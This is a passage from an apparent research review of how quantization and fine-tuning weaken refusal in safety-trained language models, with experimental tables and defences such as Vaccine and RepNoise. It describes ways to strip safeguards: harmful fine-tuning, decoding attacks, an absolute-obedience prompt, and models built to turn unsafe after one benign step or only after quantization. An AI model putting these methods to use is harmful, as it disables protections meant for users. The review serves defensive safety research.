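Other quantizers provide some evidence of a shared pattern. With Llama in the free start, GPTQ lowered compliance by 5.2 points. Its error had a median cosine of 0.32 with the default rounding error, so we would expect the shared part alone to lower compliance by about 4 points. MXFP4's cosine was only 0.07, so we would expect a fall of about 1 point, but compliance fell by 16.0 points. Either MXFP4's error lowered compliance by chance, or different kinds of rounding share something that this comparison of weights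 doesn't capture.

The results for Qwen are less consistent. Three plain 4-bit copies, which differed in group size or kept some weights at 6 bits, increased harmful continuations by 4.1 to 8.0 points, and AWQ increased them by 4.8. MXFP4 and Q4_K_M had little effect. Q4_K_M also had little effect on Llama, so not all 4-bit formats increase refusals.

Which inputs rounding damages most seems to depend much less on the format. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across ordinary texts, the errors from different methods had an average correlation of 0.82. These results are compatible with Kaya's, because some inputs may be sensitive to almost any error, while the particular error determines which way a refusal decision moves.

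### Quantization compared with noise

In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rounding looked worse for safety than random noise. They rounded the weights to 4 bits or added Gaussian noise at three strengths. They also rounded the activations or added noise to them. Rounding raised the attack success rate, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, from 10.7% to 21.0%. The weakest noise raised perplexity more than rounding did, but it raised the attack success rate to only 14.7%.

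| Change | Perplexity | ASR (%), HarmBench | ASR (%), Llama Guard 3 | ASR (%), refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Weight noise, weakest | 10.4 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| Weight noise, medium | 13.9 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 |
| Weight noise, strongest | 20.8 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 |
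| Activation noise at 10% | 15.9 | 25.7 | 37.3 | 31.5 |

Adding noise to the weights did more damage than rounding them to 4 bits only at the strongest noise setting, as measured by two of the three scorers. That setting more than doubled perplexity. Rounding the activations as well seemed to have much the same effect as adding noise to them, at least as measured by the two classifiers.

Liu and colleagues compare rounding with weight noise less directly than Kaya does, because they didn't match the lengths of the two changes. They added noise of the same typical size to every parameter, whereas rounding makes larger errors in groups with a wider range of weights. They also give only one result for each noise level, and Kaya's draws show how much a single result can vary. Razan and Shivam also found that a noise model predicted too few changed decisions at the first token. Rounding may therefore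 do somewhat more damage than featureless noise, but how much more is uncertain.

Every change in the table raised ASR, while Kaya's random errors had almost no effect on average. The starting rates may partly explain the difference. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, and noise gives each decision a 4% chance of flipping. About 38 refusals would become compliant answers and 2 compliant answers would become refusals, so ASR would rise from 5.0% to 8.6% even if the noise had no preferred direction in the weights. At a starting rate near 50%, the flips would mostly cancel, as they did in Llama's free start.

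That explanation assumes that refusals and compliant answers are equally easy to flip, which they may not be. Qwen started at 18% in Kaya's forced-start test, and the six random errors still changed that figure by only 0.4 points on average. Whether unaimed noise lowers safety therefore depends on both how many refusals the model can lose and how close each decision is to changing.

### How rounding changes close decisions

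*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests a simple rule for this in reward models, which score answers so that training can favour the better ones. It treats the margin after quantization as the original margin $m$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that the preferred answer changes is

$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, a margin of 0.5 has a 16% chance of flipping, while a margin of 2 has a chance of about 0.003%. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below $2\sigma$.

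The rule was less reliable for chat models used as judges. With a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including some with margins three to five times $\sigma$. Independent Gaussian noise is probably too simple a description of rounding in that model.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama describe the shrinking of margins that they found with the formula

$$m' \approx c\,m + b,$$

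with $c$ usually below 1. With $c = 0.8$ and $b = 0$, a refusal margin of 5 becomes 4 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.4. Neither refusal disappears, but both become easier to overturn. A negative $b$ moves every decision towards compliance, and random variation around the line can flip a decision either way.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tests the same formula on an encoder that makes a decision in one pass instead of writing a reply. The slope stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so the margins hardly shrank, but the whole line moved down by 0.43 at 4 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits. The scatter around the line also grew. The line explained 72% of the variation in margins at 4 bits but only 39% at 3 bits.

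In the first-order account, $b$ corresponds to the average of $g^{\top} D$ over the prompts, and the scatter corresponds to how much $g^{\top} D$ varies between prompts. Rounding can therefore produce a shift, noise or both, depending on the model. Harmful fine-tuning seems to produce a large shift towards compliance, since it overturns strong refusals as well as borderline ones.

### The safety basin

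These measurements also help explain the flat region that Peng and colleagues found around a safety-trained model. They scaled each random direction so that $\alpha = 0.1$ meant a change one-tenth as long as the weights in each layer. They then varied $\alpha$ from −0.5 to 0.5 in four models and counted refusal phrases in the replies to 80 harmful requests. If most of those requests have large refusal margins, small random changes won't affect ASR. Kaya's jailbreaks and forced starts produce more close decisions between refusing and complying, so they can reveal shifts inside this apparently flat region.

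The two studies also suggest roughly where quantization falls on this scale. Kaya's default 4-bit error corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.09. With plain rounding, the step between grid values is slightly more than twice as wide at 3 bits than at 4 bits, and five times as wide at 2 bits, so the corresponding errors would be about 0.20 and 0.47. Peng and colleagues report that models are completely broken beyond 0.5, so an explanation based on the size of the error fits 2-bit rounding much better than 4-bit rounding.

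Peng and colleagues measure the basin with a score called VISAGE, which averages the safety margin (100 minus ASR) over random weight changes within the tested range. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored highest, followed by Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They report that models with higher scores stay safer after fine-tuning. This is the most direct evidence that models more resistant to random changes are also more resistant to training.

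But it comes from only four models, whose ASRs already differed before anyone changed their weights. The two Llama models started below 0.4%, Mistral at 1.15% and Vicuna at 2.5%. The score may therefore partly reflect how strongly each model was trained to refuse. Comparing several versions of one model with the same initial ASR but different basin widths would give a clearer answer.

Peng and colleagues also found that small random changes to the weights made existing jailbreaks work less often. Many of these jailbreaks came from an automatic search for text that works on one exact set of weights, so even a harmless change could spoil them. This might explain some reports that compression makes models more resistant. It doesn't easily explain Llama's result in Kaya's study. That study used general jailbreak tactics, and random errors of equal size lowered compliance by only 1.1 points on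 average.

*AsFT* adds evidence that the basin's width depends on direction. It subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of its safety-trained version and calls the difference the alignment direction. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models stayed safe under much larger weight shifts along this direction than along harmful fine-tuning updates.

The paper also claims that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction, but this claim is weaker. Their average cosine with that direction was 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for directions the paper describes as random. In a model with 7 billion weights, a truly random direction should have a cosine of about 0.00001. Even within one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it should be about 0.0002. The paper's random directions are therefore much less perpendicular than expected, so it isn't clear that the harmful updates are unusual.

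The training experiment tells us more. *AsFT* adds a penalty on the part of each update outside the alignment direction:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert C_{\perp} D \rVert^2,$$

where $C_{\perp}$ removes the part along the alignment direction. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, of which 0% to 20% were harmful. Averaged over these mixtures, the share of unsafe replies was 21.5% after ordinary training and 4.1% with the penalty. Accuracy on the new task was about the same, at 83.3% and 83.8%.

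Lisa, a method that limits how far the weights drift during training, left 14.5% of replies unsafe in its better version and reduced accuracy to 79.9%. This suggests limiting the direction of the drift can work better than limiting its distance alone. The methods differ in other ways too, so a plain penalty on the length of the update would have been a better control.

### How benign training finds a harmful direction

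Training on harmful examples lowers the refusal margin because those examples reward compliance. The effect of benign examples needs another explanation, because a random update would almost entirely miss the weights' most sensitive directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a model with $n$ weights, the squared overlap between a random change of length 1 and a fixed set of $d$ directions is about $d/n$. If refusal depended on 1,000 directions in a model with 3 billion weights, the part of the change along those directions would have a length of about 1/1,700.

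They propose that benign training can start almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions and bend towards them. Early in training, the change after time $t$ is approximately

$$D(t) \approx -t\,q + \frac{t^2}{2} J q,$$

where $q$ is the gradient of the training loss and $J$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Even if $q$ has no component in the sensitive directions, $Jq$ can have one. That component grows with $t^2$, and the loss of safety grows with its square, or $t^4$. Under these conditions, training twice as long could do sixteen times as much damage.

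The proof applies only near the original weights and assumes the gradient bends that way. It also assumes the original model is optimal on the behaviour being lost, so the first-order term vanishes. This can be roughly true for the average likelihood of the refusals a model learned, but it won't be true for the margin on every request.

Springer and colleagues' experiments support part of the theory. They estimated which weight changes would most affect safe replies and measured how far fine-tuning updates overlapped with them. With full fine-tuning, most datasets that made the models more harmful produced larger overlaps than benign datasets such as dialogue summaries. The measure didn't work clearly for LoRA, and it didn't separate one harmful-looking subset of Alpaca from ordinary data. Because the measure uses the completed update, it can't show whether curvature or the initial gradient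 caused the overlap.

A benign update can leave refusal almost unchanged. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the original Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11, and it scored 1.10 after LoRA training on either mathematics problems or dialogue summaries. But Qwen3-1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.63 after LoRA training on the same mathematics set. The effect clearly depends on the model and training method.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights during training instead of only comparing the start and end. They trained a model on harmful examples and called the resulting change in the weights a danger direction. They got a safety direction from a separate round of preference training. They then trained on Dolly or Alpaca and repeatedly measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values along each direction.

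In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, benign training moved the weights steadily along the danger direction but hardly along the safety direction. In Qwen3-8B, the component along the danger direction grew from 0 to 6 while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The score then fell below 1, even though the component was growing more slowly. This drop resembles reaching the edge of a basin, although Llama-3.1-8B lost safety more evenly when trained on Alpaca.

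A component of 6 along one direction is far more than rounding would produce by chance. Assuming again that a typical weight is 0.02 and a typical rounding error is 0.0019, a random 4-bit error would have a component of about 0.0019 along the danger direction, about 3,000 times smaller than that. Ordinary rounding is therefore unlikely to remove refusal by moving the weights in the same way.

The label "danger direction" may still be too strong. Both the harmful and benign runs trained the model to imitate example answers, while the safety direction came from preference training, so some of the overlap may reflect the training method. Wang and colleagues could test this by adding a direction learned from imitating safe answers. Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that harmful and mathematical updates overlap is another reason to run this test.

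Wang and colleagues' experiments on choosing training data are stronger evidence that direction matters. For each benign example, they computed the update it would cause, scaled that update to a standard length, and compared its components along the danger and safety directions. They divided the data by these scores into five groups of 1,000 examples, then trained a separate model on each. The table gives ASR (%) after training on Dolly.

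| Model | Highest-risk group | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

With the same number of examples and the same settings, ASR could be below 5% or above 70%. The ranking also held for larger models. When groups were ranked by scores computed on Qwen3-8B, the groups at the two ends gave Qwen3-32B ASRs of 28.9% and 2.0%.

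Some high-risk examples may not have been entirely benign. A reward model that only rated each example's safety separated the most and least damaging groups almost as well on average, although it usually put the middle groups in the wrong order. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also found large safety losses after full training on the examples least similar to harmful ones. Choosing lower-risk data can greatly reduce the damage, but aggressive training can still weaken refusal.

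### One sensitivity, different directions

Compression and fine-tuning may still depend on the same sensitivity. If refusals to different requests depended on unrelated parts of the model, the effects of one random weight change should mostly cancel out across hundreds of prompts. But in Kaya's work, random errors in the weights sometimes moved Llama's overall compliance by 6 or 7 points. A signal shared by many requests would explain this, since an error that strengthens or weakens the signal affects them all at once.

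Fine-tuning could easily weaken the same signal, because training can reduce it step after step. Rounding changes the weights only once, in a direction that depends on the model and the quantizer. Making the signal ten times less sensitive to weight changes would cut the first-order effect of a given rounding error by about the same factor, but someone fine-tuning the model could make up for much of that reduction by taking more or larger steps.

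## What happens when a model is both compressed and fine-tuned?

People who adapt an open model often compress it as well. If both operations disturb the same signal, a quantized model might lose refusals faster during fine-tuning than the original model would. The evidence is mixed. Fine-tuning on harmful examples removes most refusals at both low and full precision, and few experiments change only the precision.

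### Three ways to combine them

QLoRA quantizes the model and then trains a LoRA adapter on top, so the weights go from $W$ to $W + E + BA$, where $E$ is the rounding error and $BA$ is the adapter.

Throughout quantization-aware training, the model computes its predictions with rounded weights, but each update goes to a stored high-precision copy. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, the model uses 0.3 for a stored weight of 0.34, then 0.4 once training has moved the stored weight to 0.36. Between such jumps, a small change to the stored weight doesn't affect the output, so the true gradient is zero. The software therefore computes updates as if the rounding weren't there.

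A developer can also fine-tune at full precision and quantize the result for release. Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. An update of +0.02 is lost if it moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, because both values round to 0.3. The same update becomes a full step of 0.1 if it moves a weight from 0.34 to 0.36. If weights are spread evenly between grid values, about one in five crosses a rounding boundary, so the average update is preserved with some noise added. Ordinary rounding is therefore unlikely to undo harmful fine-tuning.

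### Adding, overlapping and amplifying

Testing how the losses combine requires four models: the original, a quantized copy, a fine-tuned copy and a copy that has undergone both. Comparing their ASRs can be misleading. Suppose a request has a refusal margin of 5, rounding lowers it by 1 and fine-tuning lowers it by 4.5. The model still refuses after either change alone, with margins of 4 and 0.5, but complies after both, with a margin of −0.5. Judged by ASR, the changes would seem to amplify each other, although their effects on the margin only add. If fine-tuning alone lowered the margin by 8, the model would already comply, and any further damage from rounding would not show up in ASR.

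A better measure compares the margins directly:

$$I = m_{\text{both}} - m_{\text{quantized}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}} + m_{\text{original}}.$$

In the first example, $I = -0.5 - 4 - 0.5 + 5 = 0$, so the losses add. A negative $I$ means they amplify each other. When both changes lower the margin, a positive $I$ means they overlap. An $I$ of zero does not rule out a shared weakness, because two small changes to the same signal also add. The experiments below report ASR, so they are most informative when training is light enough to leave many refusals in place.

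### Training at low precision

*Q-resafe* reports the largest set of results, covering Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct at 4 and 8 bits. It compares four quantizers. AWQ does no training. AQLM replaces groups of weights with combinations of learned patterns and then fine-tunes. LLM-QAT updates all the weights during quantization-aware training, and QLoRA trains only its adapter.

The three methods that involve training each used one of three datasets: ten benign conversations from UltraChat, ten harmful requests with compliant answers from AdvBench, or ten examples that teach the model to be an absolutely obedient assistant. The team measured the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests from AdvBench. At 4 bits, Llama's ASR was 17% to 42% after benign training and 71% to 85% after harmful training, compared with 0.3% for the original model.

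Comparing all these figures with 0.3% mixes the effects of rounding and training. For harmful data, the paper's appendix gives the missing comparison with a model trained at full precision. The table shows Llama's ASR (%) by number of harmful examples.

| Model | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50.0 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| AQLM, 8-bit | 75.3 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
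| AQLM, 4-bit | 77.4 | 80.5 | 81.9 |
| LLM-QAT, 8-bit | 65.4 | 88.3 | 87.2 |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 71.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 83.2 | 90.4 | 92.1 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 85.3 | 94.2 | 95.7 |

Training alone accounts for about 50 of the 71 to 85 points at ten examples. The 4-bit models exceed the full-precision model by another 21 to 35 points, and the 8-bit models exceed it by 15 to 33. Going from 8 to 4 bits adds only 2 to 6 points. Rounding errors probably don't cause most of this apparent amplification, because they are so much smaller at 8 bits that any excess they caused should nearly vanish there.

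Most of the excess therefore probably comes from how the methods train. They update different parts of the model, and Kim and colleagues found that training settings alone can greatly change how much safety is lost. The excess shrinks with more data. With 100 examples, 4-bit AQLM is within two points of full precision, although LLM-QAT and QLoRA remain well above it. For Gemma after 100 examples, ASR was 70.0% at full precision and 66.0%, 75.9% and 70.9% with the three 4-bit methods, so quantization did not consistently raise it.

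Training for obedience produced a similar pattern. After ten passes through the obedience examples, Llama's ASR was 68.2% at full precision, 73% to 77% at 8 bits and 76% to 83% at 4 bits. These figures aren't comparable with those for harmful examples, because the test prompt changed too. The new prompt told the model that it was no longer an AI language model and should obey the user absolutely.

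The paper gives no result for training on benign data at full precision, so we can't tell how much of the 17% to 42% ASR comes from rounding and how much from training. The amount of training is also unclear, because the main text describes ten UltraChat samples while the appendix describes one pass through UltraChat. Elsewhere, the paper reports ASRs without training of 17.4% for 4-bit AWQ and 23.9% for NF4, the rounding format designed for QLoRA. If these figures are reliable, rounding alone would account for all of LLM-QAT's 16.9% and more than half of QLoRA's 42.3%. But their sampling settings are unclear, and the same comparison gives 19.2% for an 8-bit method, a surprisingly large loss of safety for such a small change.

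### The AWQ figure

AWQ's reported ASR on Llama is 42.4% under a decoding attack, which changes how the model samples its tokens to make refusals less likely. The original Llama already had an ASR of 25.1% under the same sampling, so the increase is 17.3 points, not 42.1. Without that baseline, the 42.4% figure makes rounding without any training look as damaging as QLoRA on benign data.

Other sampling settings gave smaller increases. In the table, top-k limits the choice to the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p limits it to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. The figures are ASR (%) for Llama.

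| Sampling | Original | AWQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8 | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8 | 29.2 | 30.3 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1 | 35.9 | 38.2 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2 | 34.1 | 35.0 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1 | 39.1 | 42.4 |

Across the six settings, AWQ raised Llama's ASR by an average of 11.8 points at 4 bits and 10.0 at 8 bits. It raised Gemma's by an average of 6.2 and 6.0. AWQ weakened refusal in these tests, but the effect hardly depended on the size of the rounding error, so it may have another cause, such as a difference in software.

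*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found that average harmfulness was higher at a sampling temperature of 0.7 than at 0 in every Llama-based model, but not in the Mistral-based ones.

The mismatch also affects a general conclusion of *Q-resafe*, that quantization-aware training usually preserves more safety than quantizing after training if the data are benign. On Llama, that ranking depends on comparing LLM-QAT's ASR of 16.9% under ordinary sampling with AWQ's 42.4% under attack. AQLM, which the paper classes as quantization after training, had an ASR of 18.5%, about the same as LLM-QAT.

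Other reviews reach the opposite conclusion. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) says earlier work consistently found that quantization-aware training reduces safety, but was inconclusive about plain quantization. The later version of the study by Kharinaev and colleagues also found methods that train while quantizing, including QLoRA, less safe than plain quantization.

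That ranking makes sense if the training data cause most of the safety loss. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* replaced the answers in Dolly with answers the model had written itself. Training on these answers improved safety after one pass and reduced it slightly after more passes, far less than training on the real answers did. Quantization-aware training that imitates the original model's output might therefore avoid much of the loss.

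### Does rounding make later training more damaging?

*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) makes the comparison that *Q-resafe* lacks. Le used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat and a GPTQ-quantized copy on the same data, 100 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries. The attack success rate was 89.4% for the full-precision model and 83.7% for the quantized one. Their harmfulness scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 4.82 and 4.80.

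The quantized model was no easier to corrupt in this test, but ASR was already near 90% at full precision, so rounding could not have raised it much. Repeating the comparison with ten harmful examples would be more informative, because *Q-resafe* found its largest gap in that setting.

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) argues that quantized models are substantially more vulnerable during fine-tuning. It attributes this to rounding error, which shifts the model's safety before training begins and then distorts the path that training takes.

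A simple approximation helps to explain the account. Let $q$ again be the gradient of the training loss at the original weights, and $J$ its matrix of derivatives. The quantized model starts at $W + E$, where the gradient is approximately $q + JE$. After $t$ small steps of size $\eta$, its weights differ from those of a model trained at full precision by about

$$E - t\eta\,JE.$$

The first term is the shift that was there at the start. The second comes from following a slightly different gradient at each step, and it grows with training. To first order, the resulting difference in the refusal margin is

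$$g^{\top}E - t\eta\,g^{\top}JE,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the margin.

Either term can be positive or negative, so this calculation alone doesn't explain why a quantized model usually loses more refusals. In Kaya's tests, rounding made Llama-3.2-3B comply less before any further training, so the initial shift can favour refusal. The general claim needs evidence that rounding errors tend to point in a harmful direction, or that the higher-order terms left out here usually do harm. Both terms also shrink as $E$ shrinks, so the account poorly explains the large gaps in *Q-resafe* at 8 bits.

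The paper's remedy, ExSQF, addresses each part of this explanation. To reduce the initial shift, it gives the adapter starting values computed from the rounding error and a projection based on a safety matrix. After training, a refinement step corrects deviations in the path.

The projection matters because a small adapter can't cancel the whole rounding error. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random errors, the 16 largest components contain about 1.6% of the total squared error, so a rank-16 adapter could remove no more than that. The adapter has a better chance of protecting refusal if it removes the part of the error that affects safety most.

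According to the paper, ExSQF restores safety better than an existing safety-aware method does at full precision, while preserving performance on the new task. That would make it a useful defence, but it is weak evidence that rounding caused the damage. Removing all the rounding error would only recover what ordinary full-precision training produces, so ExSQF must also counteract some of the damage from fine-tuning itself to outperform a full-precision defence.

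### Harmful calibration data

*Q-resafe* warns that harmful examples in the data used for quantization can sharply reduce safety. This warning is based on methods that all trained on those examples, including the compliant answers. The team classed AWQ as needing no such dataset and did not vary its calibration data. The results therefore don't show what happens when harmful text is used only for calibration.

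Ordinary calibration with harmful requests as the sample texts should help a model keep refusing them if it refuses them before compression, but it should also help the model keep complying if harmful fine-tuning has already taught it to comply.

A different objective can turn harmful prompts into a repair. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca data with 5% harmful examples, then quantized its weights and activations to 8 bits. They calibrated on 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones. A linear classifier at each layer, trained on the original safety-trained model, told the two kinds of prompt apart. For each prompt, the quantizer adjusted its scaling and clipping settings to reduce

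$$(1-y)\,\lVert Wh - \hat W \hat h \rVert^2 + y\,\lambda \log\left(1 + e^{-(w^{\top}\hat h + b)}\right).$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, $h$ is an activation, hats mark quantized values, $w$ and $b$ define the classifier, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the safety term. On harmless prompts, the quantizer keeps the layer's output close to the fine-tuned model's. On harmful prompts, it pushes the activation further onto the side that the classifier labels harmful.

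ASR fell from 40.4% to 7.9%, while the MMLU score fell only from 48.0% to 47.2%. Rounding to 8 bits changes the model so little that the safety term is a much more likely cause of the drop in ASR than the lower precision. In another test, on a model fine-tuned with 10% harmful data, ASR was 8.7% when three-quarters of the calibration prompts were harmful and 15.8% when half were. With only harmful prompts, nothing in the objective preserved ordinary ability, and the model's replies became incoherent.

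### Can tests before an update guarantee safety after it?

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can't guarantee the safety of every combination of compression and fine-tuning by testing the original model, however thoroughly.

They define a set $O$ of forbidden request-reply pairs. A model $f$ is aligned if $f(x) \neq y$ for every pair $(x, y)$ in $O$. It is robust to a dataset $V$ if it stays aligned after one gradient step on $V$, whatever the step size. The theorem is that, under mild conditions, an aligned model need not be robust to $V$, even if $V$ is harmless, and that no number of queries to the model can establish whether it is robust.

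The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. If two successive layers compute $W_2 W_1 x$, then replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$ changes the gradients but leaves every output the same. For example, if the matrices are single numbers, weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1. The effect of a small training step on that output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second. The same step on the same example therefore changes the second model's output about 50 times as much. With full matrices, it is possible to choose $A$ so that one step on $V$ produces a particular forbidden reply.

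The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Its definition of robustness is also very strict, requiring a model to stay aligned after a step of any size, even one large enough to wreck it. In the construction, $A$ is chosen for a particular update. Under these assumptions, the theorem rules out a universal guarantee from behavioural tests, but a developer can't use it to estimate how likely a normal model is to fail.

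Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. At each stage, they computed what the weights would be after one training step on 32 harmless Alpaca examples. They rewarded safe answers at the current weights and harmful answers at the updated weights. The table shows the percentage of replies to AdvBench requests that the Llama Guard 3 classifier rated safe.

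| Model | Before | After Alpaca (same 32 examples) | After Dolly | After school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 85.2 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

One harmless fine-tuning step removed nearly all the safe answers from the fragile models. Before that step, they looked about as safe as the ordinary Llama and safer than the ordinary Mistral. The effect carried over to other everyday instructions but mostly not to mathematics. With steps one-tenth as large, the team couldn't produce a model that passed the safety tests beforehand and failed them afterwards.

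The ordinary Llama hardly changed after one step, so these results don't mean that normal safety training leaves every model this fragile. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such fragility ever arises without someone training for it. Unlike the fragile models in the proof, the ones they trained did not behave exactly like the originals, so a sufficiently broad test might have found a difference. They reply that someone hiding the fragility could add any known test to the training data.

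The theorem covers gradient steps, not rounding, but rescaling weights can affect both even when it leaves the full-precision model's outputs unchanged. Some quantizers, including the one in *Q-realign*, use such rescaling to make rounding less damaging. Two models with identical full-precision outputs can therefore also behave differently after quantization. Attackers exploit this kind of difference when they prepare a model to misbehave only after quantization.

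## Do defences against fine-tuning also work against compression?

Some defences against fine-tuning probably also work against compression, but researchers have rarely checked. They usually test these defences by fine-tuning the defended model, not by compressing it. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular content. Training methods that tolerate noise helped the forgetting survive both quantization and retraining, while a cruder method helped mainly against quantization.

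The shared-fragility hypothesis predicts that a model defended against fine-tuning will keep refusing after compression. A defence can also limit the damage from fine-tuning a model that is already compressed, which is useful but doesn't test this prediction.

### Training for stability

The best-known defences date from 2024, and they make different assumptions about what fine-tuning breaks. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) assumes that fine-tuning shifts the model's activations. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights from $W$ to $W + D$, the layer's output for an input $x$ changes from $Wx$ to $Wx + Dx$. Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing despite such shifts.

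Each training step passes the same batch of harmful requests and safe answers through the model twice. After the first pass, the software computes how the loss $L$ depends on the activations $e_l$ at each layer $l$, and chooses the perturbation

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l} L}{\lVert \nabla L \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \nabla L \rVert$ is the length of the gradient over all layers together and $\rho$ sets the size of the perturbation. If the whole gradient were (3, 4), with length 5, and $\rho$ were 2, the perturbation would be (1.2, 1.6). To first order, no other perturbation of that length raises the loss more. On the second pass, the software adds these perturbations to the activations and updates the weights to lower the loss anyway. This doubles the training time, but the developer doesn't need to know what data later users will train on.

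Huang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B either ordinary safety training or Vaccine, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, some of them replaced with harmful ones. When 5% of the examples were harmful, a classifier flagged 42.8% of the Vaccine model's replies as harmful, compared with 52.6% of the ordinary model's. Much of that gap was already there when none of the examples were harmful (42.4% compared with 48.6%). When 20% were harmful, the rates were 56.6% and 60.0%, so the harmful examples had raised the Vaccine model's rate slightly more than the ordinary model's.

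This defence has the clearest reason of the early ones to work against compression. Rounding changes a layer's output from $Wx$ to $Wx + Ex$, where $E$ is the rounding error, and a model trained against the worst shift of a given length should tolerate any rounding shift no longer than that. But Huang and colleagues did not measure the length of the shifts from rounding, and their main experiments include no compressed model. They also tried training with random noise, which resembles rounding more closely than an aimed perturbation does, but it worked less well against fine-tuning. One noise setting left 56.0% of replies harmful and cut accuracy on the sentiment task to 73.8%, while the figures for an aimed perturbation were 49.0% and 93.6%.

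### Removing harmful content and rehearsing attacks

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from the observation that safety training leaves the ability to write harmful answers in place, where fine-tuning can easily recover it. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove that ability. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly lists it under the elimination of harmful representations. The loss has three parts:

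$$L = \ell_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The first term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The second pushes its activations on harmful text towards random noise, so that later layers have little information to build an answer from. The third makes harmful answers less probable.

Rosati and colleagues then attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with harmful fine-tuning. The table gives a classifier's average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weakest attack used 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, and the strongest used 10,000 at a higher one.

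| Defence | Before attack | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Extra safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine, $\rho = 10$ | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

RepNoise did far better than the others here, but Rosati and colleagues report that higher learning rates, more data, or harmful examples from a different dataset can still defeat it.

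The main RepNoise experiments don't include compression either. If harmful content is gone from the model, a compressed copy that stops refusing should produce little of it. But rounding might disturb the weight changes that removed that content. One fine-tuning result is a small warning sign. After harmless training on one text-generation dataset, the weakest attack raised the RepNoise model's score to 0.27 instead of 0.08. On the other four datasets, the score stayed at 0.08 or below.

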